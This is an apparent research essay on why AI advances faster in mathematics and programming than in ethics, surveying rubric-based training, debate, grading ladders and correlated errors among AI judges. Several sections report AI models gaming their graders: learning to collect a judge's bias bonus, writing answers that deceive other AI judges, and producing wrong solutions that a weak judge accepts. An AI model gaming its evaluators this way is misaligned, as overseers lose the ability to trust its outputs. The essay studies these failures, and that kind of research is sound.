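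Definitions are hard for people as well. *Formalization of QFT* also attributes some of the trouble with long projects to the amount of text a model can handle at once, a limit unrelated to verifiers. But even a partial check seems to help. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* reports that AI judges could predict which definitions would cause problems, and that seeing the first pieces of work that used a definition could make the judges more accurate.

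Similarly, in programming, code can pass its tests and still be poorly designed. In an example from *Needle in the Repo* (2026), AI agents had to write code that adds numbers of several types. One solution defined addition separately for each type. It passed every test because the tests checked only the sums, but supporting another type later would require writing another definition and changing the library's interface.

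*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) reviews research on this weakness. When researchers added more requirements for the code's structure, the share of tests that agents passed fell by 27 percentage points on average. More capable models tended to write more bloated code, and detailed instructions did not prevent this. However, Larsen and Moghaddam found no change in the number of design faults after Java projects adopted AI agents, so it is unclear how much harm agents do in practice.

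Karpathy suspects that models write ugly code because their training has no reward for elegance, or not a good enough one. He sees no fundamental obstacle and thinks the companies just haven't done it yet. *Needle in the Repo* gives his view some support, since it uses programs to check certain features of the code's structure as well as its behaviour. Some kinds of good design may lack an automatic check only because nobody has written one.

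The corresponding contrast in ethics is between checking whether an argument is valid and deciding whether to believe its premises. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out that a proof checker certifies only that the conclusion holds if the hypotheses do. That is usually enough for mathematicians, because they accept the axioms and can treat any further hypothesis as part of the theorem. But a surgeon who acts on the conclusion also needs to know whether the hypotheses are true.

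Models may also struggle to check premises themselves. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that on some tasks, including recalling facts, checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it. Models can't improve themselves on such tasks, although they can on sudoku. A model with a mistaken view about killing will probably rely on that view when it checks a premise about killing. There seems to be no study of whether AI has advanced faster at testing validity than at weighing premises, so the evidence for this contrast is weaker than for those in mathematics and programming.

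### Skills that models learned by imitation

Models write good prose, translate well and give sensible answers about moral cases, although no program can decide whether they have done any of these properly. Some kinds of progress therefore do not require an automatic verifier.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared three language models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes. The writers and the models each wrote passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, and the writers then compared passages without knowing which came from AI. When the models had only instructions and examples, the writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained models on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62% of cases.

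That training used no verifier. The models learned by imitating some of the best prose available, and they beat talented early-career writers. The experiment did not test whether the models could write better than the 50 authors.

One proposed explanation for why models acquired some skills without a verifier but lack others is that imitation can bring a model only to about the level of the people it copies. Going beyond them requires a check that doesn't depend on their opinions. Silver and Sutton argue that imitation is enough to reproduce many human abilities competently but is unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence on many important tasks. Human ratings have a similar limit, because a model can't learn from its raters to prefer a good strategy that they undervalue.

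Games offer the clearest evidence. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program trained to play a strategy game. After learning only to predict human players' actions, it ranked above 84% of human players. After 44 more days of training with rewards for winning, it ranked above 99.8%. Imitation was still indispensable. In a simplified version of the experiment, an agent that used no human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 936 for imitation alone and 1,540 for the full method.

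The general reason for the ceiling, according to *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that a learner has no mechanism for improving on its experts without a reward or some other correcting signal. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found an exception in *Transcendence*. They trained models to predict moves in human chess games, without any reward for winning. Models that had seen only players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, reached a rating of about 1,500.

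They did this by averaging out their teachers' mistakes. Suppose each of many players finds the best move 40% of the time and makes each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A model that copies them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. In general, a model that copies a group exactly earns the mean of the players' average rewards, which can't exceed the best player's average. But in this example, a model that always plays the group's most common move finds the best one every time. This works only if the players make different mistakes. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found that models could not surpass their teachers when the training data were less diverse.

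In ethics, averaging might remove careless slips, but not errors that a whole society shares. A model trained on the writings of a society that accepted slavery might defend slavery more skilfully than any of its teachers. Silver and Sutton similarly argue that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People corrected such ideas by testing them against the world. Averaging also wouldn't help much with the surgeon case, since philosophers' disagreements about it are mostly not random slips.

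The evidence supports a loose version of the hypothesis. Imitation can take a model to the level of good human work and sometimes a little further, but there is no clear case of it taking one far beyond the best people in its training data.

AI's success with mathematics in prose may be a counterexample to the claim that the gap comes from the lack of an automatic verifier. According to *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), roughly half of the AI systems that claimed gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad worked purely in natural language. However, such models have usually practised on problems with checkable answers, and they may have carried skills over from that practice. If skills carry over to ethics too, the missing verifier matters less. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Toner names whether skills carry over in this way as one of the questions that will determine how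 far AI advances.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) contains some early evidence. It introduced o1, one of the first models the company trained heavily by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Human raters greatly preferred an early version to the older GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some ordinary writing tasks. Gains also varied among subjects with checkable answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the score rose from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology. The physics questions probably needed more reasoning and the biology questions more knowledge. Models have since improved at analysing moral cases, so some of the reasoning skill may carry over, but other parts of their training have also changed.

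### Agreement before the checker

People have to build verifiers. The small program at the centre of Lean has only limited mathematics built in, as *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* explains. Even the real numbers come from Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that earlier users wrote. *MathAdv* (2026) found problems in the geometry of curved spaces that nobody can yet state in Lean, because Mathlib lacks the definitions. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026) says its researchers trust their formal proofs mainly because this library is carefully designed. Money and labour can therefore make an uncheckable question checkable, so they and the verifier are not entirely separate explanations for the gap.

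But the people who wrote Mathlib already agreed on how real numbers behave. If a company paid 500 philosophers to write a library of moral axioms, Lean would check proofs from these axioms as quickly as any others. Consequentialists would still reject the library if it forbade killing the patient, and their opponents would reject it if it required it.

The strongest rival explanation for the gap is prior agreement about what counts as correct, which is also one reason mathematics has an automatic verifier. Such agreement helps even without a verifier program. For example, DeepSeek used experts' grades to train its AI judge of prose proofs.

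If checkability includes any reliable way of telling right answers from wrong ones, such as expert agreement, it plausibly explains most of the gap between mathematics and ethics. Neither subject depends on experiments, and formal proof advanced quickly from little data, so differences in experiments or data don't seem to explain most of it. The lack of an automatic verifier probably explains a smaller part. In most of the best-known mathematical results of 2026, no proof checker seems to have guided the search, though checkable problems probably helped to train the models. It may not be possible to give an exact share. The summary of Karpathy's talk, which an AI model wrote, gives a rough formula that multiplies verifiability by training attention, data coverage and economic value. If the factors do multiply, the effect of each depends on the size of the others, so the gap can't be neatly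 divided among them.

Differences in spending are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because no company is known to have put as much effort into a single moral question as OpenAI put into the Navier–Stokes problem. If one did, and philosophers who had disagreed about the surgeon case came to accept its answer, the lack of a verifier would look much less important.

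## Can a verifier be built for questions that have none?

A company that wanted to spend as much on the surgeon case as OpenAI spent on the Navier–Stokes equations would first need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. AI researchers and philosophers have made five main proposals for judging work that no program can check.

| Proposal | How it would judge a moral essay | What a pass would show |
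|---|---|---|
| Rubrics | An AI judge works through a list of criteria | The essay has the listed features |
| Debate | A judge reads one model's defence and another's attack | The attack did not persuade the judge |
| The ladder | Philosophers grade models, which grade better models | The essay meets standards that began with philosophers |
| Carl Shulman's plan | Developers trust the way of reasoning that does best on checkable questions | The essay is probably right, if that way of reasoning also works in ethics |
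| Carlsmith's plan | AI runs experiments to find better methods of evaluation | The essay passes a method that has caught known mistakes |

Rubrics and the ladder check quality by someone's standards, and debate checks whether a judge agrees. Only Shulman's plan is meant to check whether a moral premise is true, and it depends on an untested assumption.

### Rubrics and AI judges

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, extended reinforcement learning to medical and science questions that need more than a right-or-wrong check. Each question has its own rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge uses to grade the model's answer. A program turns the grades into a reward, and training continues much as it does in mathematics.

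This invented rubric is for an essay on whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five. The last column shows the grades for an essay whose answer is no.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the essay do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the best case for operating | 3 | Yes |
| Explains how the surgeon differs from the bystander who turns the trolley | 3 | Yes |
| Answers the strongest objection to its own conclusion | 2 | No |
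| Reaches a clear conclusion | 1 | Yes |
| Misdescribes a moral theory | −1 | No |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) gives a standard formula for the reward. It is the total weight of the good features an answer has and the bad features it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the features, with negative weights counted as positive. This essay earns (3 + 3 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.8, and an essay that defended the surgeon could earn the same.

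Gunjal and colleagues compared training with rubrics to training with AI judges that give one overall mark. Their best rubric method did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and 7% better on a set of hard science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics for grading, so it partly measures the skill that the training rewarded.

The essay above lost two points for not answering the strongest objection. With more training, the model might learn to answer it, or it might learn to write "The strongest objection fails on closer inspection", which a careless judge could accept.

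Mahmoud and colleagues found many mistakes of this kind when they trained a small model on medical questions, using either a weak or a strong AI judge, and compared the judge's decisions with those of three leading models. The weak judge increasingly credited answers for criteria they did not meet. All three leading models rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly marked as met early in training, and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the mistakes, a judge credited an answer for something it had not said, such as a missing reason.

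Using a strong model as the judge does not fix a bad rubric. When the three leading models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and only 9% penalised faults. The surgeon rubric has the same imbalance. Rubric writers can easily list what a good essay should mention but cannot list every way it can mislead.

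*RubricArmor* (2026) shows that poor answers can earn full marks when a machine-written rubric leaves out an essential criterion. In ethics, people also disagree about which criteria are essential. A consequentialist might not require an essay to discuss whether the surgeon uses the patient as a means, while a Kantian might give that criterion the most weight.

Researchers usually can't tell how much of a rising score comes from exploiting the judge's biases, because they don't know the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by giving a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for answers that praised themselves or used certain words. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The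 untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training raised this to 47.4 with the ordinary judge but lowered it to 36.1 with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

The models found a bias in the judge sooner when the feature it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. This is a bad sign for ethics, where good essays tend to be cautious and to mention several views. If a judge slightly overvalued caution, models trained on its grades would probably soon write essays that take no position.

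*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect such problems without knowing the truth. A second, stronger judge grades the same answers throughout training. If its scores fall while the first judge's rise, the model is probably exploiting the first judge. A fixed bias in the second judge can't explain this pattern, because it would shift all its scores by the same amount. But even when the judges agree, the model may be exploiting both. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that some models did well partly by learning to write answers that deceived other AI judges too.

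*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports the most encouraging results. The researchers trained a small model to write stories, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge compared stories in groups of eight rather than giving absolute marks, and each story's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. Every 100 steps, the researchers added a new criterion, such as plot or character, and gave the newest criterion half the total weight. They chose 100 steps because training longer on one criterion kept improving that criterion while the stories as a whole got worse.

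Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on about 71% of the pairs. The method also raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for an ordinary fixed rubric.

So training without an exact verifier can produce real improvement, at least where people's preferences are a good test. A story that most readers enjoy more is probably better, but the surgeon may still be wrong even if most readers prefer an essay that defends what the surgeon did.

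### Debate

In debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, decides who wins. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one, so that a judge could supervise models more capable than itself.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution and another wrote a critique. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solution was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remainder. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results.

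Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an exact checker gave the rewards. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with an AI judge alone and training with an exact checker. But in early experiments the critic learned to win almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may have kept out useful explanations.

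In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge on programming and logic problems. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues say the same may hold for tasks no program can check, but they present this only as a hypothesis. In ethics, it would be hard even to confirm that the critic is better than the judge.

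People can also benefit from debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological topics, before and after reading a debate between AI models. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a modest gain given that guessing would be right half the time. By design, about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, which made them more likely to choose the false statement. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not improve accuracy.

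Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit. In groups of identical AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in groups of different models.

Skilful rhetoric can mislead human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate who had committed the crime in detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the evidence that favoured that side. This shifted the verdicts of 369 participants towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the study kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least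 one AI judge. But training a model to win debates would favour rhetoric that sways judges in this way.

These experiments all used questions with known answers. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) instead ran debates on 145 moral and opinion questions, most of them about dilemmas. They recorded which side each model favoured, described to it a judge who probably held the opposite view, and let it choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side the judge was likely to prefer.

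The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally favoured. But when another AI compared arguments by the same model, it rated those for the other side as better. The researchers could not check whether persuasiveness or rated quality was the better guide to the truth, or calculate how often the judge was right, as they could have done with a factual question.

Models that debate a moral question can also end up agreeing. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that when models reached the same verdict, they tended to cite similar values, typically sharing about three out of five. One model may have given the other a good reason to change its mind, or the other may just have adopted its language.

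Debate could still improve moral arguments by exposing conflicts between beliefs. If an essay claims that it is always wrong to kill one person to save five, a critic can raise the trolley case. But if the essay's defender replies that the bystander should not turn the trolley either, the judge has to rely on their own moral opinion to decide which view is more plausible.

### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" to get AI models beyond the level of their judges. Philosophers grade the models on how well they do philosophy, and developers use the grades to improve the models. If people can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own, the improved models will be somewhat better than the philosophers. Those models then grade the next generation, and so on. Graders assess the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion.

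The plan depends on being able to recognise work better than one could produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, an influential moral philosopher, did excellent work than to match it. A commenter on Forethought's site replied that this ability was "not at all obvious".

Some evidence supports it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* had models choose the best of several stories they had written. A stronger model, used as the standard of quality, usually preferred the chosen story to a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a bigger model. But this shows only that a model can recognise its own better attempts, while the ladder needs graders who can recognise work better than anything they could write.

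METR found that current models overrated work by models at least as strong as themselves. If graders tend to be lenient with stronger models, a process in which each model grades the next stronger one will, at each step, reward some work that only looks better.

The standards may also drift. Suppose each generation's standards have a 0.95 correlation with the previous generation's, and the changes are independent. After ten generations, the correlation with the philosophers' original standards is 0.95^10, or about 0.6. Some drift is intended, since the models are meant to become better judges than philosophers. But people at the bottom of the ladder could not tell whether a surprising verdict on the surgeon came from better judgement or accumulated errors.

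Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different lines of models and trusting the answers they converge on. Their agreement would be good evidence if the lines were independent, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that greater skill may not lead to agreement, because the ideal Kantian philosopher may be no better or worse than the ideal utilitarian. There is some reason to expect this, since philosophers today often agree about which papers are excellent while disagreeing about their conclusions.

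### Trusting what works elsewhere

Carl Shulman's proposal, as Bentham's Bulldog describes it, is meant to avoid relying on anyone's taste in philosophy. Developers would train several very capable AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, another to simple general principles. Developers would test the systems on questions with known answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put moral questions to the most accurate system and trust its answers.

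Mathematics and forecasting test habits that matter in ethics, such as noticing contradictions, weighing evidence and admitting uncertainty. But a habit can succeed in one field for reasons that don't apply in another. Suppose the best system strongly prefers simple theories because they have done well in physics. Because of that preference, it might conclude that people should always do what has the best outcome, and therefore that the surgeon should operate. Simple theories may succeed in physics because the physical world follows a few general laws. Consequentialists and their critics disagree about whether morality does too.

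A reader commenting on Forethought's site suggested that people should adjust for known differences between checkable and uncheckable subjects, and ask whether a system's rules are plausible in themselves. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the plan should also test systems on uncheckable questions where people are confident of the answer. This is sensible, but it brings human opinion back into the test. For example, a society confident that slavery was acceptable would have rejected a system for condemning it.

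Another reader challenged one of Bentham's Bulldog's main examples of unverifiable knowledge, that stars continue to exist after they pass beyond the observable universe. The reader argued that people believe this because tested theories of physics imply it, though nobody can check it directly. The reader thought ethics was similar, but no theory that has passed tests of this kind implies that the surgeon may or may not operate.

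Evidence is mixed on whether training on mathematics and code improves other kinds of reasoning. The early o1 model's gains in mathematics and coding did not extend to some writing tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* reports that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as developers have trained more on the checkable ones, which suggests that the skills carry over only partly.

Models also write well, but this is weak evidence that skills carry over from mathematics. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on feedback about writing itself. Bowkis and colleagues think this training is the more likely reason models write well.

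None of this tests Shulman's idea directly. Researchers could choose the reasoning rules that do best in mathematics and forecasting, then see whether the same rules do best in other checkable fields, such as medical diagnosis. If they usually did, that would be some reason to trust them in ethics. However, Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers cannot directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task if they cannot evaluate performance on it. Someone would still have to judge whether ethics is enough like the checkable fields for the rules to work there too.

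### Testable research first

Carlsmith proposes using AI to improve how we evaluate research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this research is experimental, and some is conceptual work much like philosophy. Carlsmith would automate the experimental part first, because people can evaluate it fairly well. Large numbers of AI systems could then run experiments to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part.

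For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce the results with the model's help. If they succeeded using debate but failed without it, that would be evidence that debate helps people evaluate work beyond their own expertise.

Carlsmith suggests a similar test for philosophy. Researchers would plant subtle mistakes in arguments, find people who miss them, and see which kinds of AI assistance enable those people to catch them. For example, they could change the meaning of "should" between two premises of the argument about the surgeon. The planted mistakes would serve as an answer key. This is probably the closest thing to a test suite that anyone has proposed for philosophical arguments.

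A verifier built from planted mistakes would have a gap where ethics most needs a check, on disputed moral premises. Researchers can plant an ambiguous word or an invalid step because they know it is a mistake, but they can plant a false moral premise only if they already know which premises are false. They could use uncontroversial examples, such as the premise that slavery is acceptable, but people would need little help to spot those.

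Carlsmith also suggests evaluating the system that produces an answer, much as a reader might trust a physics textbook because of its authors' reputation. Researchers could study how a model behaves in thousands of situations, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception. This could show that a model was giving its honest opinion about the surgeon, but not that the opinion was correct, since honest, careful philosophers have reached opposite opinions.

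In a May 2026 paper that is also about alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute give reasons to doubt that people would notice if the plan went wrong. They assume that the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. The problem is tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. Systems trained on human judgement of these tasks learn its errors, and human reviewers tend to miss those errors because they make them too.

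Moral judgement has errors of this kind. For example, philosophers' answers to the footbridge and trolley questions depended partly on the order in which they were asked. A model trained on those answers could learn the same sensitivity to order, and reviewers who shared it might not notice the error.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training AI systems on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, produce too much work for people to check, or rely on arguments that people can't follow.

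One particular concern is evidence that looks independent but isn't. Suppose ten AI-written papers support the same conclusion, and each alone would double the odds in its favour. If the papers are independent, together they raise even odds to 1,024 to 1, but if they all repeat the same evidence, the odds rise only to 2 to 1. Copies of one model share their training and are likely to share assumptions, so ten papers by them could provide little more evidence than one.

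Scientists have often corrected shared errors by testing their ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on such corrections, because they might learn of a mistake only after releasing a dangerous system. Moral philosophers have a different problem, because no experiment could provide evidence against a moral premise in the way that Michelson and Morley's did against the aether.

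Carlsmith also doubts how far AI help can extend human judgement. A huge team of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI debates about it. Bowkis and colleagues recommend some of the same kinds of experiments as Carlsmith, such as testing whether AI help lets non-experts judge work that experts can already evaluate. They disagree mostly about how much such experiments can establish. Someone still has to decide whether a method that works for string theory will also work where no experts can confirm the results, and that decision is hard to check.

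Bowkis and colleagues note that dividing a hard question into parts helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Lean can check the logic of the argument about the surgeon, and researchers could study whether such killings would frighten people away from hospitals. But the premise that the surgeon should not kill the patient is as hard to check on its own as it was within the argument.

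## Would more AI labour settle moral questions or only add arguments?

AI companies could set millions of copies of a model to work on ethics even if nobody ever builds a verifier for moral premises. One argument predicts that this would produce a great deal of writing and few answers:

1. AI makes moral arguments cheap to produce.
2. Assessing a moral argument is still slow.
3. An answer counts as settled only when competent people have assessed the arguments, accept it and no longer treat the question as open.
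4. Therefore, more AI labour will produce more moral arguments but not more settled answers.

AI can write essays easily, but it may not produce new ideas as easily. Strohmaier concedes that current models struggle to produce innovative insights. A thousand AI essays about the surgeon might contain a dozen different arguments, most of them already in print. The repetition would at least make the essays easier to assess, since a reader who has dealt with an argument once can skip its copies.

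The definition of a settled answer allows for some trust. Most mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups without reading its enormous proof. If philosophers came to trust AI assessors in the same way, an answer could become settled without people reading much of the argument for it.

The argument also doesn't explain why assessment is slow. If philosophers have more arguments than they can read, faster reading would help. It would help very little if they have read the arguments and still disagree, as they do about the surgeon after several decades.

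### A bottleneck model

Suppose philosophers take ten years to answer a moral question, six to find and write up arguments and four to assess them. If AI does the finding and writing 100 times as fast, that part takes about three weeks, but the assessment still takes four years. The whole job is then about 2.5 times as fast.

In general, if AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor *k*, the whole speeds up by

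1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how moral philosophers' work divides between the two parts. But they show that the share matters far more than the model's speed. At 60%, a model that wrote instantly would barely improve on one that wrote 100 times as fast as a person.

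Even the smaller speed-up makes the pessimistic conclusion too strong, because AI labour still adds some answers, though it adds mostly arguments. If producing arguments is 60% of the work and AI does it 100 times as fast, philosophers reach answers about 2.5 times as fast.

The model assumes that each question still needs only four years of assessment. If easier writing led to 2.5 times as many arguments, and somebody had to read them all, assessment would take ten years and AI would have saved no time. The growing number of journal submissions is an early sign of this pressure. The model also assumes that assessment ends in agreement. If it doesn't, a faster process only gets philosophers to a well-informed disagreement sooner.

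### The measurability gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a similar bottleneck for the whole economy. Let *m*_A be the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage, and *m*_H the share whose results people can afford to check. The paper defines the measurability gap as

Δ*m* = *m*_A − *m*_H.

If AI could do 70% of tasks cheaply and people could afford to check 50%, the gap would be 20 percentage points. The paper predicts that the gap will widen because computing power keeps growing while human time does not.

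The gap can mislead because it compares two totals. If AI could cheaply do half of all tasks and people could afford to check only the other half, the gap would be zero, even though people could afford to check none of AI's work. The paper therefore also defines a "verifiable share", which counts only the tasks that AI can do cheaply and people can afford to check.

In the paper's formula, the cost of checking a task is *w* × *t* / *S*, where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the truth is known, and *S* is the expert's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. No later event will reveal whether it is permissible for the surgeon to kill the patient, so the formula gives an infinite cost for checking that premise. This overstates the difficulty of checking moral arguments as a whole,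 because people can check their logic and many of their factual premises, but it describes the disputed premise well.

The paper also warns that automation could weaken people's ability to check work. Experts learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks early in their careers, and AI is taking over those tasks. Philosophers likewise learn to assess arguments by writing papers that others criticise. If students leave the writing to AI, there may be fewer competent assessors in twenty years, which would make assessment, already the slow part of the work, even slower. AI tutors might prevent this by giving students more practice than they get now.

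### Letting AI assess the arguments

If human reading is the bottleneck, AI could do the reading too. Suppose that each assessor gives an argument a score equal to its true quality plus an error. The errors have standard deviation *σ*, and the errors of any two assessors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error of *n* assessors is then

*σ*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

We can treat each assessor's error as the sum of a part that all the assessors share, with variance *rσ*², and an individual part, with variance (1 − *r*)*σ*². Averaging shrinks the individual parts, which tend to cancel, but leaves the shared part unchanged. With *r* = 0.3, the typical error of the average can't fall below √0.3 × *σ*, or about 0.55*σ*, however many assessors there are. The table gives this typical error as a multiple of *σ*.

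| Assessors | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

By the same formula, *n* assessors do as well as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, a number that can never exceed 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.3, a million assessors do as well as about 3.3 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when each chose the better of two answers to the same question. Each model chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

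Copies of one model are even less independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of a small Qwen model and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of the stronger MiniMax. At those correlations, a million copies provide as much evidence as one to two independent judges.

Using different models helps only somewhat, because they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading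 ones, which raised the panel's worth from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (93.3%).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of people were about twice as independent as the models.

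*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) comes closest to showing what might happen in ethics. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer. But the majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer. The extra models made it more likely that at least one had the right answer but didn't help anyone pick it out. The researchers could identify the best model because they had an answer key.

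Shared training text probably explains much of this. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models from more than twenty developers had to name a tree, and 95% of the answers were "oak". Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared predictions by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models were most biased largely on topics where people had already been biased before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that the models learned the bias from people. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covers only five topics.

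### Do models agree about ethics?

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 short moral cases to human annotators and to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. Two models gave the same verdict 91% of the time, slightly more often than two people did (88%). The gap was much larger for the reasons they chose from a list of ten moral principles, such as avoiding harm and keeping promises. In everyday cases, the models' reasons overlapped by 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for people. A panel of three models would therefore probably raise fewer different considerations than a panel of three people, even when both panels reached the same verdict.

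*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave several language models a questionnaire with 119 positions on subjects such as human nature and society, and the models agreed on only about half of the positions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its models reasoned about morality in broadly similar ways but did not give identical answers.

When models do agree, they may be repeating what people wrote. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) had models answer as physicists and philosophers of science with various backgrounds, and their average answers differed from those of the real groups by about 8% to 9%. If a model mostly reflects the opinions in its training data, counting its answers alongside those of philosophers means counting some of the same opinions twice.

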